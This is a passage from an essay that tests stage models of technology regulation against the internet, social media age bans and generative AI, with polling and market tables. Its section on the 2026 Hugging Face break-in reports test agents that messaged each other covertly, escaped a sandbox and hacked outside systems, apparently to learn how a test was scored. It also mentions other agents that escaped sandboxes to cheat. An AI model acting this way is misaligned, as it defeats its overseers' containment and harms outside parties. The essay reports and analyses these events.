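Five days after the Supreme Court's ruling, the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. Governments were to avoid undue restrictions and keep any necessary laws simple, predictable and minimal. In 1998 Congress barred new taxes on internet access for three years. It made an exception to the hands-off approach for children's privacy, with another 1998 law that required sites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13, which is why most social networks later set 13 as their minimum age.

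Investors were just as enthusiastic. The table compares the Nasdaq Composite, a share index heavy with technology companies, with the Pew Research Center's figures for internet use.

| Date | Nasdaq Composite | American adults online that year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1995 | 1,052 | 14 per cent |
| 10 March 2000 (peak) | 5,049 | 52 per cent |
| 9 October 2002 (low) | 1,114 | 59 per cent |
| End of 2005 | 2,205 | 68 per cent |

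The Nasdaq index lost 78 per cent in two and a half years and did not regain its peak until 2015. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90 per cent, and many online shops closed. Yet Americans kept going online throughout, and by official figures their online retail spending more than tripled between 2000 and 2005. The crash did not lead to internet regulation, though Congress did pass an accounting law in response to the corporate scandals of those years.

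Smaller alarms continued. In July 2006, amid reports of predators on MySpace, then the leading social network, the House voted 410 to 15 to make schools and libraries restrict access to such sites, but the Senate let the bill die. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) classed such episodes as "technopanics", meaning intense public, political and academic responses to a new medium, especially one that young people use. Thierer argued that these responses typically move from a frightening scenario to a call for control without examining whether the evidence links the two. Thierer saw no evidence that the internet was causing greater problems than earlier technologies had, and preferred education and gradual adaptation to regulation.

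When Pew first asked in 2014 whether the internet had been good or bad for society, most Americans still said it had been good. Polls since then have found opinion becoming less favorable.

| Poll | Internet has been good for society |
|---|---|
| United States, 2014 (internet users) | 76 per cent |
| United States, 2018 (internet users) | 70 per cent |
| United Kingdom, 2024 (adults) | 40 per cent |
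| United Kingdom, 2025 (adults) | 33 per cent |

*Declining Majority of Online Adults Say the Internet Has Been Good* (Smith and Olmstead 2018) gives the American figures, and Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025) gives the British ones. The pollsters asked different questions, so the gap between the countries means little, but opinion of the internet worsened in both. In the American poll, the share who called the internet bad barely changed. People moved from "good" to "some of both", and the share answering "good" fell most among those over 65. Many more users, 88 per cent, said the internet had been good for them personally.

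### The second wave

Politicians' attitudes changed faster than public opinion in the polls. After the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election in 2016, politicians began to ask how social media had affected voters. Facebook told Congress in 2017 that posts by a Russian propaganda organisation might have reached 126 million Americans. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to it.

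The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) predates the Cambridge Analytica scandal, although it began to apply two months after the scandal broke. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012, and legislators adopted it in April 2016. It replaced a 1995 directive, so Europe had privacy rules almost as soon as it had the web. The GDPR requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and regulators can fine them up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

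The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, regulates more of how platforms work. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to minors. Fines can reach 6 per cent of turnover. The European Commission imposed the first fine, €120 million, on X (formerly Twitter) in December 2025. A companion law on market power limits the largest companies' ability to favour their own services. In the United States, a judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but another judge cleared Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, of a similar charge in November 2025. Congress has changed the law less. In 2018 it removed Section 230's protection for sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking, but efforts to repeal the section had not succeeded by its thirtieth anniversary in 2026.

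Public debate about the internet came to focus on children in the 2020s. In Britain the turning point was the case of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who killed herself in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm. A coroner found in 2022 that social media had contributed to her death, and Parliament passed the Online Safety Act the next year. Australia went furthest, passing a law in November 2024 that required platforms to keep out users under 16 or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The rule took effect on 10 December 2025.

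The platforms removed about 4.7 million Australian accounts, according to PISM's *Bans on children's access to social media*. But the regulator's first evaluation found that more than eight in ten teenagers were still using social media three months later, and that most children aged 10 to 15 were using it as often as before, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026). The regulator blamed poor age checks. The share of children with an account fell only from 52 to 42 per cent, according to Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). Few of them needed technical workarounds, since only 7 per cent reported using a VPN, software that hides a user's location.

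Other governments copied the idea before they knew whether it worked:

- **Britain** announced in June 2026 that it would ban social media for under-16s from early 2027.
- **The European Commission** proposed a ban for under-13s in September, with limited, supervised access until 15, according to Ayobami (2026), in *Countries move to ban social media for children*.
- **California** will forbid platforms to offer addictive features to under-16s from early 2027.
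- **Canada's** government introduced a bill under which a new regulator could ban under-16s from platforms that fail to show they can remove harmful content, as PBS's *Britain is banning children from using social media* describes.

Malaysia postponed its ban from June 2026 to January 2027 after companies declined to check users' identity papers. France's parliament approved a ban for under-15s in July, but the country's top court blocked it on 14 August as an infringement of free expression, according to The Jerusalem Post. Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have rejected full bans. *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026) counts more than 60 countries formally exploring restrictions but only seven that have implemented a ban. Perrino thinks most governments prefer rules about safer design, which would make the Australian model the exception.

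In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, and awarded her $6 million. Her lawyers challenged the products' design rather than the posts on them, which helped them get around Section 230. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reported that the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Both companies appealed in July.

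### Do social media harm adolescents?

Legislators acted while researchers were still arguing about how much harm there was, if any. Amy Orben, whose four-stage cycle of panics covers this kind of worry, is one of the main researchers in the dispute.

Orben and Andrew Przybylski published the best-known estimate in 2019, using three large surveys of 355,358 adolescents in Britain and the United States. Such data allow thousands of defensible analyses, depending on which questions count as "well-being" and which background factors a researcher controls for, so a researcher who picks just one can get almost any answer. Orben and Przybylski therefore ran the plausible combinations and examined the full range of results. More use of digital technology was associated with lower well-being, but it explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being among adolescents, a correlation of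 about 0.06. In the same data, wearing glasses had a stronger negative association with well-being, and regularly eating potatoes had one almost as strong.

The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, with two colleagues, replied in 2020 that these choices had hidden the harm. Averaging across all screens mixes television with Instagram, and averaging across all adolescents mixes boys with girls, for whom the link with social media is stronger. They also objected to "variation explained" as a measure, because a small percentage can accompany a large difference between heavy and light users. For example, Yvonne Kelly and colleagues found in 2018 that, in one of the British surveys, 14-year-old girls who spent five or more hours a day on social media scored 50 per cent higher for depressive symptoms than those who spent one to three hours. For boys the gap was 35 per cent.

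That gap does not show which came first, because unhappy teenagers may go online more. A 2025 study by Luisa Fassi, Orben and others found that British adolescents with a mental health condition spent about 50 minutes more a day on social media than those without one. The psychologist Candice Odgers raised this objection to Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* in 2024. That year the book became a best-seller, and its call for a minimum age of 16 for social media reached politicians in many countries.

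Haidt's strongest argument is that social media can harm a whole group, including those who don't use it. A girl who leaves Instagram while her friends stay on it may only become lonelier, so comparing users with non-users in the same school would miss the harm. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin came close to testing this. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, and they compared students' health surveys before and after it reached each campus. Mental health got worse by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. This is good evidence of a causal effect, but the subjects were college students, and the Facebook of 2004 had no algorithmic feed or short videos.

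In the largest experiment, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid adults to give up Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 American election. Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among those who gave up Facebook and 0.04 among those who gave up Instagram. Studies that follow children over time have had conflicting results. Jason Nagata and colleagues reported in 2025 that when American children between about 9 and 13 used social media more than they usually did, their depressive symptoms were higher a year later, but higher symptoms were not followed by heavier use. Later that year, researchers at the University of Manchester followed 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 and found no sign that heavier use led to later symptoms.

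The Australian ban could eventually provide the best evidence, but it can't yet. If leaving a platform improves mood by 0.06 standard deviations, and the ban took accounts from one child in ten, average mood would rise by 0.006 standard deviations, which no survey could detect. Haidt could fairly answer that the benefit appears only when most of a child's friends also leave, but nobody has been able to test that in Australia because most children stayed on the platforms.

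Overall, the evidence suggests a small average harm, with possibly larger effects for some groups. Consistent with this, Orben and three colleagues found in 2022 that heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later mainly among girls aged about 11 to 13 and boys aged about 14 to 15.

### Panic or late recognition?

The second wave's fears about privacy and market power had a basis in fact. Cambridge Analytica took Facebook users' data, and a court found that Google had broken the law. Calling the wave a panic wrongly implies that these fears will fade because they were false. The complaints came late because the harm grew with the size of the companies, and neither Google nor Facebook existed in 1997.

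Fear of disinformation, at least in the form it took after 2016, looks more like a panic. Gregory Eady and colleagues matched Americans' Twitter feeds with surveys from the 2016 campaign. They found that one per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposure to Russian influence accounts. They found no measurable link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

The debate over social media and children's mental health is harder to classify, although it resembles earlier scares in many ways. In Orben's account of the television panic, a 1989 editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* warned against minimising television's effect merely because straightforward, validated research was lacking, and supporters of age limits now reason in much the same way. Orben also cites Twenge's claim about teenage mental health as an example of how people link a new technology to whatever troubling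 trend is under way. But radio companies never had internal research like Meta's, which a former employee leaked in 2021. In one of Meta's surveys, 32 per cent of teenage girls said that Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. The effects are small, but they appear in experiments as well as surveys. This evidence makes "panic" too strong a word, but it does not justify the certainty with which some governments have legislated.

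Rimm's numbers were wrong, but the fear behind the 1995 scare over online pornography partly came true. In a 2023 report the Children's Commissioner for England found that 27 per cent of young people had seen pornography by the age of 11. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a Texas law that makes pornographic sites verify their users' ages, allowing much of what it had refused to allow in 1997.

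### Order, timing and ending

| Date | Pornography and children, United States | Social media and children, Australia |
|---|---|---|
| First public use | 1993 | 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public |
| First organised warning | 1995 at the latest | 2011, when American paediatricians described "Facebook depression" |
| Peak of opposition or attention | 1995 to 1996 | Not before 2024 |
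| First binding rule | 1996 | 2015, on cyberbullying |
| First national statute on the main hazard | 1996 | 2024 |
| Settlement or reversal | 1997, reopened in 2025 | None yet |

The regulatory lag is three years for pornography and eighteen for social media.

Share prices from 1995 to 2005 fit the hype cycle better than anything in the history of the car or of recombinant DNA, with a steep peak, a collapse and a slow recovery. Internet adoption doesn't fit, because Gartner puts mainstream use after the trough, and more than half of American adults were already online when the market peaked. The number rose every year of the crash. The hype cycle would have been useful to an investor in 2000 but not to a legislator, since Congress wrote its hands-off laws while the market was still rising.

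The tech panic cycle describes 1995 to 1998 well. Campaigners and journalists spread a bad statistic, politicians acted on it, and fear subsided as millions more people went online. After that the model fails. Its last stage is "moving on", but the largest wave of regulation began about twenty years after the internet came into mass use, and it grew as people used the internet more. Grady and Castro's concept of "micropanics" does not account for the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and age limits in several countries.

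The warning-shot sequence fits Britain, where Molly Russell's death came before the statute. It does not fit the GDPR, which legislators adopted before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, or the Australian law, which owed more to a best-selling book than to any single disaster. In Downs's model, attention declines once people see the cost of a remedy, but attention to children's use of social media had not declined by late 2026.

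Orben's cycle comes closest to matching the second wave, because the research did arrive too late to guide policy. But Orben expected politicians to hand the question to researchers and wait, whereas Australian politicians legislated first. The cycle also predicts that the worry will move on to a new medium with nothing resolved, which could still happen.

Online pornography and social media both involved the internet and raised concern for children, but a forecaster who used the lag for pornography to predict the lag for social media would have been wrong by fifteen years.

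Neither episode has ended as any of the models predicts. The 1997 settlement lasted 28 years before the Supreme Court reopened it, and Australia's rule is less than a year old and is widely evaded. The most durable result of the first wave is Section 230, which Congress wrote in response to a single libel case and which has outlasted the indecency ban passed with it.

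## Generative AI since 2022: scoring forecasts made from stage models

Anyone who fits a stage model to the car or the internet already knows what happened next. Generative AI (software that produces text, images or computer code on request) allows a fairer test because people published their judgments of which stage it had reached while events were still under way. Grady and Castro placed it on the tech panic cycle in May 2023, and Gartner's analysts placed it on the hype cycle in the summer of 2024. A test of the warning-shot sequence came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's computers.

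The main hazard to score is loss of control, meaning an AI system that does serious damage its operators never intended. Americans also worry about jobs, but a scorer who chose unemployment would find hardly any rules to record.

### A forecast without a date

In 2023 Grady and Castro wrote that the panic over generative AI was still rising. They traced it to 2022, when an artist won a state fair prize with an AI-generated picture, and said it had since spread through newspaper headlines, Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, and a letter with more than 25,000 signatures that called for a pause in AI development. ITIF's press release, *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"*, described the peak as near. Grady and Castro expected fear to fall after the peak as people got used to the tool. But they gave no year or range of years for the peak or for the final stage, when they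 would let lawmakers act.

They didn't name an indicator either. The best one available is a question the Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year since 2021, about whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The concern figures below come from McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The usage figures come from separate surveys, collected in Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

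| Survey on concern | More concerned than excited, all adults | Same, adults under 30 | Adults who had used ChatGPT that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 per cent | 31 per cent | Not yet released |
| December 2022 | 38 per cent | 29 per cent | No figure |
| Summer 2023 | 52 per cent | 42 per cent | 18 per cent |
| August 2024 | 51 per cent | 39 per cent | 23 per cent |
| June 2025 | 50 per cent | 47 per cent | 34 per cent |
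| June 2026 | 52 per cent | 55 per cent | 44 per cent |

Concern jumped by 14 points between December 2022, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old, and the summer of 2023. Grady and Castro wrote in the middle of that jump, so they were right that fear was rising, but it then leveled off. The latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the small changes since 2023 mean very little. Meanwhile, the share of adults who had used ChatGPT more than doubled. A 2023 forecast that concern would stay the same would have been within two points of every later survey, a better record than that of the tech panic cycle.

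The total does not show that concern moved in opposite directions in different age groups. In 2022 adults under 30 were the least worried group. By June 2026 a majority of them were more concerned than excited, for the first time, and the share who were more excited had fallen from 25 per cent in 2021 to 11 per cent. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell every year after 2023, from 59 to 47 per cent, as Grady and Castro would expect. But adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, so this fall occurred in the half of the population with less experience of it.

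Using AI does seem to have shown people its benefits. In Pew's survey of February 2026, 30 per cent of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5 per cent said they hurt it. Yet 40 per cent expected AI to be bad for society over the next twenty years, against 16 per cent who expected it to be good, and 63 per cent thought it was advancing too quickly. People have long judged the internet the same way, as good for themselves but more doubtful for everyone else. McClain (2026) reports in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that young adults are the gloomiest about both.

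Worry about jobs is probably part of the reason. The share of under-30s who think AI will reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years rose from 61 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2026. Familiarity with AI can't do much to calm this fear, because seeing a chatbot do good work makes job losses more plausible.

Grady and Castro could reply that the peak still lies ahead, and nothing in their model rules that out. In their account of recorded sound, the panic began around 1908 and faded only after American musicians ended their recording strike in the 1940s, some 35 years later. If the panic over generative AI began in 2022 and lasts as long, it will continue until the late 2050s. Their advice to lawmakers would then be to hold off new rules on generative AI for a generation. A forecast loose enough to fit this timeline can't be proved wrong, and it doesn't help a legislator predict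 what will happen next year.

They could also object that Pew's question doesn't measure hysteria, since people can be more concerned than excited without being hysterical, and that a count of alarming headlines might well show a peak in 2023. But in their model fear deflates when "the public embraces the new tool", so public opinion is a reasonable place to look for that decline.

Some of their judgements about particular fears have held up better than others. They listed cybersecurity among the real risks that panic was drawing attention away from, which looks right after July 2026, though their example was deepfakes. They also mocked a warning that "A.I. agents" would spread misinformation, because people would be using the tool to do it. That was a fair description of ChatGPT in 2023, but by 2026 companies were running hundreds of agents without anyone directing their individual steps.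 In the tech panic cycle, people gradually get used to a technology, but this one changed a good deal while they were doing so.

The United States came close to following Grady and Castro's advice, since Congress passed no general law on generative AI, but Americans did not become calmer. According to Pew, the share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62 per cent in 2024 to 67 per cent in 2026. This change reflects party politics as much as views of AI, since the figure rose by 20 points among Democrats after Donald Trump returned to office and fell by nine points among Republicans.

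### Where Gartner put generative AI

Generative AI first appeared on Gartner's yearly chart of emerging technologies in 2020, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). It was still near the start of the curve in 2021. Gartner left it off the August 2022 chart, which featured the metaverse and NFTs (digital certificates of ownership). ChatGPT came out that November and had 100 million users within two months. In 2023 generative AI was back on the chart, close to the peak.

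Gartner's analysts disagreed on how long generative AI would take to reach the plateau. When it was at the peak, their AI chart put it five to ten years away, according to MarTech's *What does the future hold for genAI?*, but their emerging technologies chart put it two to five years away, according to Neowin. In June 2024, Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) placed generative AI past the peak and two to five years from the plateau. Gartner (2024) repeated in August that it was past the peak but gave no date for the plateau. The forecast to score is therefore a descent into the trough, followed by a plateau between mid-2026 and mid-2029.

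Generative AI's descent on Gartner's own charts came on time. It was in the trough by August 2025 (BigDATAwire, 2025), and coding assistants and similar applications were climbing the slope in May 2026, according to Hwang, a reporter for the Korean site Digital Today who was relaying an article in The Register. These placements do little to confirm the forecast, because the analysts who made it also decide each year where the technology stands.

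Gartner doesn't always move technologies through the stages in order, either. In 2024 it moved cloud AI services backwards along the curve because so many new generative products had reliability and cost problems. Its 2024 forecast placed generative AI at a single point on the curve, but by 2026 Gartner was rating thirty generative AI technologies separately. Hwang reported that none of the thirty had reached the plateau by May. Two months later, Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) predicted that virtual assistants and applications would reach it "soon".

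In July 2024, Gartner (2024) placed generative AI for procurement, the buying of a company's supplies, at the peak and expected it to reach the plateau within two years. At the start of that year, nearly three-quarters of procurement leaders had expected to adopt it by December. A year after the forecast, Gartner (2025) announced that the technology had entered the trough. To meet the deadline, it would have had to cross the trough and the whole slope in the next twelve months. None of the thirty generative technologies had crossed both by May 2026, so the forecast almost certainly failed.

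### The stage depends on the indicator

For the general forecast, outside indicators are mixed. In August 2024, during the worst stock-market fall in two years, Fortune (2024) connected Gartner's placement with a growing sense that the generative AI bubble had begun to deflate. Spending then accelerated. Gartner now projects worldwide AI spending of $2.59 trillion in 2026, 47 per cent more than in 2025, as Kelsey Brandt reported in The National CIO Review.

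Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, doubled its quarterly revenue in a year, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct* (2026). Measures of what businesses do with AI moved much less. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat. Gartner (2026) found that 17 per cent of organisations had deployed AI agents and that more than 60 per cent expected to within two years. The table lists these figures alongside Pew's figure for chatbots and gives the phase each would suggest on its own.

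| Indicator in 2026 | Reading | Phase suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's quarterly revenue | $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier | Still climbing towards the peak |
| Organisations with AI agents | 17 per cent, with most others planning to follow | Near the peak |
| Companies reporting any effect on profit | 37 per cent, flat | Trough |
| American businesses that use AI | About 25 per cent, rising gradually | Slope |
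| American adults who use chatbots | 49 per cent, up from 33 per cent in 2024 | Plateau |

Someone could find a row in the table to support any of the five phases except the first. Gartner could fairly answer that its vertical axis shows expectations, which revenue and usage don't measure. But expectations are hard to read too. TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) reports that only 3 per cent of organisations are saving money through AI productivity gains, yet 85 per cent plan to spend more. The low savings seem like grounds for disillusionment, but the spending plans suggest that executives aren't disillusioned.

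The biggest fall may also still be to come. In October Gartner (2026) warned that the owners of AI data centres could have to write off more than $3.5 trillion of their spending by the end of 2030 if they keep building at the present pace. They would need $8.5 trillion in revenue by then to cover what they have announced, pay for the financing and earn a 12 per cent return. If investors lose that money, historians will probably put the peak some years after 2023, and the trough of 2025 will look like a pause in the rise. People might still keep using AI, as Americans kept going online through the dot-com crash.

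### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a long task by itself, using software tools. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company wanted to measure how well its newest models could hack. It ran them in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards so that the results would show their full ability.

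The agents were not supposed to contact each other, but in May some began exchanging messages through Artifactory, a program OpenAI used internally to store software. In early July agents compromised Artifactory badly enough to cause an outage. Others then exploited a previously unknown flaw in it, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research computers. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI said that nobody had intended any of it, and that the models were trying to solve the tests.

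OpenAI's admission was public by 22 July. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes the company's phrase "unprecedented cyber incident". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent by OpenAI but found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had first reported that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder. METR's investigators thought that most were trying to learn how the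 test was scored, a motive that hiding the solutions would not have prevented.

The break-in qualifies as a warning shot, but a politically weak one. The agents injured nobody, the victim was a technology company that bore no grudge, and a layperson needs a fair amount of explanation to see why it was alarming. It was also not the first of its kind. The Decoder notes that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had reported agents that escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major companies.

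### Consequences of the break-in

The companies reacted first. OpenAI's report includes a plan to tighten its network, monitor the written reasoning of its models and centralise its response to incidents.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped all training and testing of its most capable models because another research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

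These changes are substantial, but OpenAI chose them and can reverse them. Anthropic's pause has a weaker link to the break-in. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model, and said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that no incident had prompted it.

California's lawsuit is the clearest government response. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI over the attack, calling it a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The suit asks a court to apply existing law and creates no new rule.

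The European inquiries have two causes: the companies' disclosures about escaped agents and the EU's AI Act. The disclosures prompted the European Commission to question OpenAI and Anthropic, and by mid-October it had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps within the month. Its power to investigate comes from the AI Act, adopted in 2024, which had long set 2 August 2026 as the day the Commission could begin to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission would have had the same powers without the break-in, but less reason to use them. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*.

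Europe also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, through an amendment that came into force on 27 July, days after OpenAI's admission. Legislators had agreed on the amendment before the break-in, so it isn't evidence that they dismissed the event, but it does show how little a single event can change a timetable already under way.

Washington took its strongest measures before the Hugging Face affair, so that warning shot cannot have prompted them. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump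 Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

Since then President Trump has sent mixed signals. He called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" in September, set up a task force on superintelligence in October, and told foreign leaders in November that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Congress has debated several proposals, including a draft from Anthropic, published by Politico on 16 October, that safety advocates considered weaker than the main bill. It had passed none of them by early December, when members were weighing tighter controls on chip exports, aimed at China.

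On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The General Assembly had already created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, so the break-in at most added urgency.

Its effect on public opinion is unknown. Pew finished its survey on 28 June, nine days before the main period METR investigated. An AP-NORC poll in October found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast, but most had already told Pew so in February.

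### Order, timing and ending

| Date | Generative AI |
|---|---|
| First public use | 2020 for some software developers, 2022 for the general public |
| First organised warning | 2023 at the latest, with the letter calling for a pause |
| Peak of opposition or attention | Not before 2023, and possibly still ahead |
| First binding rule | 2023, in China, mainly on content |
| First national statute on the main hazard | 2024 in the European Union, none in the United States |
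| Settlement or reversal | None yet |

The AI Act counts as a law on the main hazard because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and its preamble mentions problems of control. Europe's regulatory lag is therefore two years if measured from ChatGPT, or four if measured from the first access to its predecessor, GPT-3. In the United States, the lag is at least four years and still growing.

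**Order.** The tech panic cycle correctly predicted that fear would rise quickly once people heard of the technology. Its prediction that fear would then fade as use spread appears wrong as of late 2026, since use more than doubled while concern stayed level. Generative AI followed Gartner's order on Gartner's own charts but not on other indicators. The warning-shot sequence fails in Europe, where a binding law came two years before the break-in. In the United States, a warning, some dismissal and a harmful event have so far come in the predicted order, but no binding rule has followed. Downs's cycle predicts that attention will fall once people see the cost of a remedy, but Pew's series shows no such decline.

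Grady and Castro gave no timing for their forecast. Gartner's forecast range has not yet ended, but its one short deadline almost certainly passed without the forecast coming true. The warning-shot sequence has no deadline either, and five months is too short to count against it, since Congress took eighteen months to get from Ribicoff's first hearings to the car safety law of 1966.

It is too early to score how these forecasts end. The tech panic cycle ends with fears proving exaggerated, but most of the fears concern things that haven't had time to happen. Pew, for example, asks about jobs over the next twenty years. A verdict on chatbots in 2026 would also leave out agents, which hardly any member of the public had used when the panic supposedly began. Someone who scored the car in 1930 would have recorded a settlement that lasted only until 1966. The warning-shot sequence ends with a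 stable system of rules, but the Commission has barely begun to use its powers, and American policy changed several times in 2026. Gartner's forecast falls due first, when its range for the plateau ends in mid-2029.

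## What the five cases share and where they differ

Cars, recombinant DNA, nuclear power and the internet are old enough to compare over decades, and generative AI now has enough dated events to include. Recombinant DNA and the internet each have two columns because the harm that people feared changed. The timing row gives the years from first public use to the first peak of opposition, because one case can't show whether reactions keep a regular pace. The last two rows name the models whose order of stages or predicted ending matched events.

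| | Car, US | DNA research, US | Modified food, EU | Nuclear power, US | Online pornography, US | Social media, Australia | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public use | About 1896 | 1973 | 1996 | 1957 | 1993 | 2006 | 2020 to 2022 |
| First organised warning | 1913 at the latest | 1973 | 1980s | 1956 | 1995 at the latest | 2011 | 2023 at the latest |
| Peak of opposition | 1923–25, 1965–66 | 1976–77 | About 1999 | 1979 (protests), 1986 (polls) | 1995–96 | Not before 2024 | Not before 2023 |
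| First binding rule | 1901 at the latest | 1976 | 1986 (Denmark) | 1946 | 1996 | 2015 | 2023 (China) |
| First national statute on the main hazard | 1966 | None | 1986 (Denmark), 1990 (all members) | 1954 | 1996 | 2024 | 2024 (EU), none (US) |
| Settlement or reversal | About 1930, reopened 1966 | 1982 | 2004, opt-outs 2015 | None lasting | 1997, reopened 2025 | None yet | None yet |
| Regulatory lag in years | About 70 | 3 | −6 | −3 | 3 | 18 | 2 to 4 (EU), at least 4 (US) |
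| Timing: years to first peak | 27–29 | 3–4 | About 3 | 22–29 | 2–3 | 18 or more | 1 or more |
| Order that fitted | Panic cycle and Downs, to 1930 | Panic cycle | None | Hype cycle, for orders | Panic cycle, to 1998 | None | None so far |
| Ending that fitted | Warning shot, hype cycle | Panic cycle | None | Downs, in the 1990s | None | Not over | Not over |

DNA research is the only case in which a single model, the tech panic cycle, correctly described both the order of stages and the ending for the whole period. The pace also varied widely, with opposition peaking within four years of first use in three cases and after more than twenty years in the other two.

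The regulatory lag ranges from minus six years for modified food to about seventy for the car. *Regulatory lags for New Technology*, a set of notes from 2013, distinguishes such lags from a "regulatory delay", in which a feasible technology has to wait for permission. Companies needed permission to run a nuclear power station or sell modified food in Europe, so averaging those cases with the car would not give a typical lag for either group.

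Some lags also depend on what counts as a rule. If only a statute counted, and not the NIH guidelines, the lag for DNA research would be 53 years and still growing. The 2013 notes put the lag for computer hacking at about thirty years, but by their own dates Congress legislated in the mid-1980s, some twenty years after people began manipulating telephone networks.

### Patterns that hold, and some that don't

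In six of the seven columns, a group named the main hazard within five years of first public use, and in two of those it did so beforehand. This pattern is specific enough to be disproved, and the car may be an exception. But it has little value as a forecast, because rules followed some of these warnings quickly and others slowly.

Local rules did not always come before national ones. American states regulated cars some 65 years before Congress passed a safety law, and Denmark acted on modified organisms four years before the rest of the European Community. But Congress moved first on nuclear power and online pornography, and the Cambridge city council voted for its moratorium two weeks after NIH released its guidelines. Local authorities do tend to step in where they think national rules leave a gap, as Cambridge did for researchers without federal money. However, a forecaster could find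 a gap almost anywhere, so this pattern is hard to refute.

All four older technologies met opposition more than once. The second wave came about forty years after the first for cars, about 22 years for DNA and nearly thirty for the internet. New uses seem to explain only part of this pattern. Opposition returned after DNA technology moved from laboratories into food and the internet from web pages to social media, but hardly anyone protested when bacteria were first used to make human insulin. Americans reopened the argument over cars in the 1960s, when they were using them for much the same things as before but more people were dying.

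Settlements have a clearer record. Three of the four in the table broke down after 11 to 36 years, and only the one for DNA research has lasted. Even the car safety system of 1966 changed. According to Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, the federal agency had largely stopped writing new rules by the mid-1980s, after heavy losses in court, and recalled defective vehicles instead.

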